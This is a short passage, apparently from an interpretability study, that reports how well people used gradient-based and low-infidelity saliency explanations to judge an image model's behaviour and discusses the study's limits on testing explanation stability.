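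|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Designed for low infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each person judged each type of explanation twice, so every row has 32 answers. Smoothing the gradient produced just one more correct answer. The explanation designed for low infidelity helped much more, but the comparison favoured it because it was designed to measure the effect of changing one half of the image, which is what people had to identify.

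The study is small and did not isolate stability. Smoothing also lowered infidelity, so even a large improvement would not have shown that stability was the cause. Participants also judged random images one at a time, but people can see instability only by comparing explanations of similar inputs. A direct test would give people several nearly identical cases with either stable or unstable explanations, hold faithfulness constant, and measure how well they predict the model's next output.
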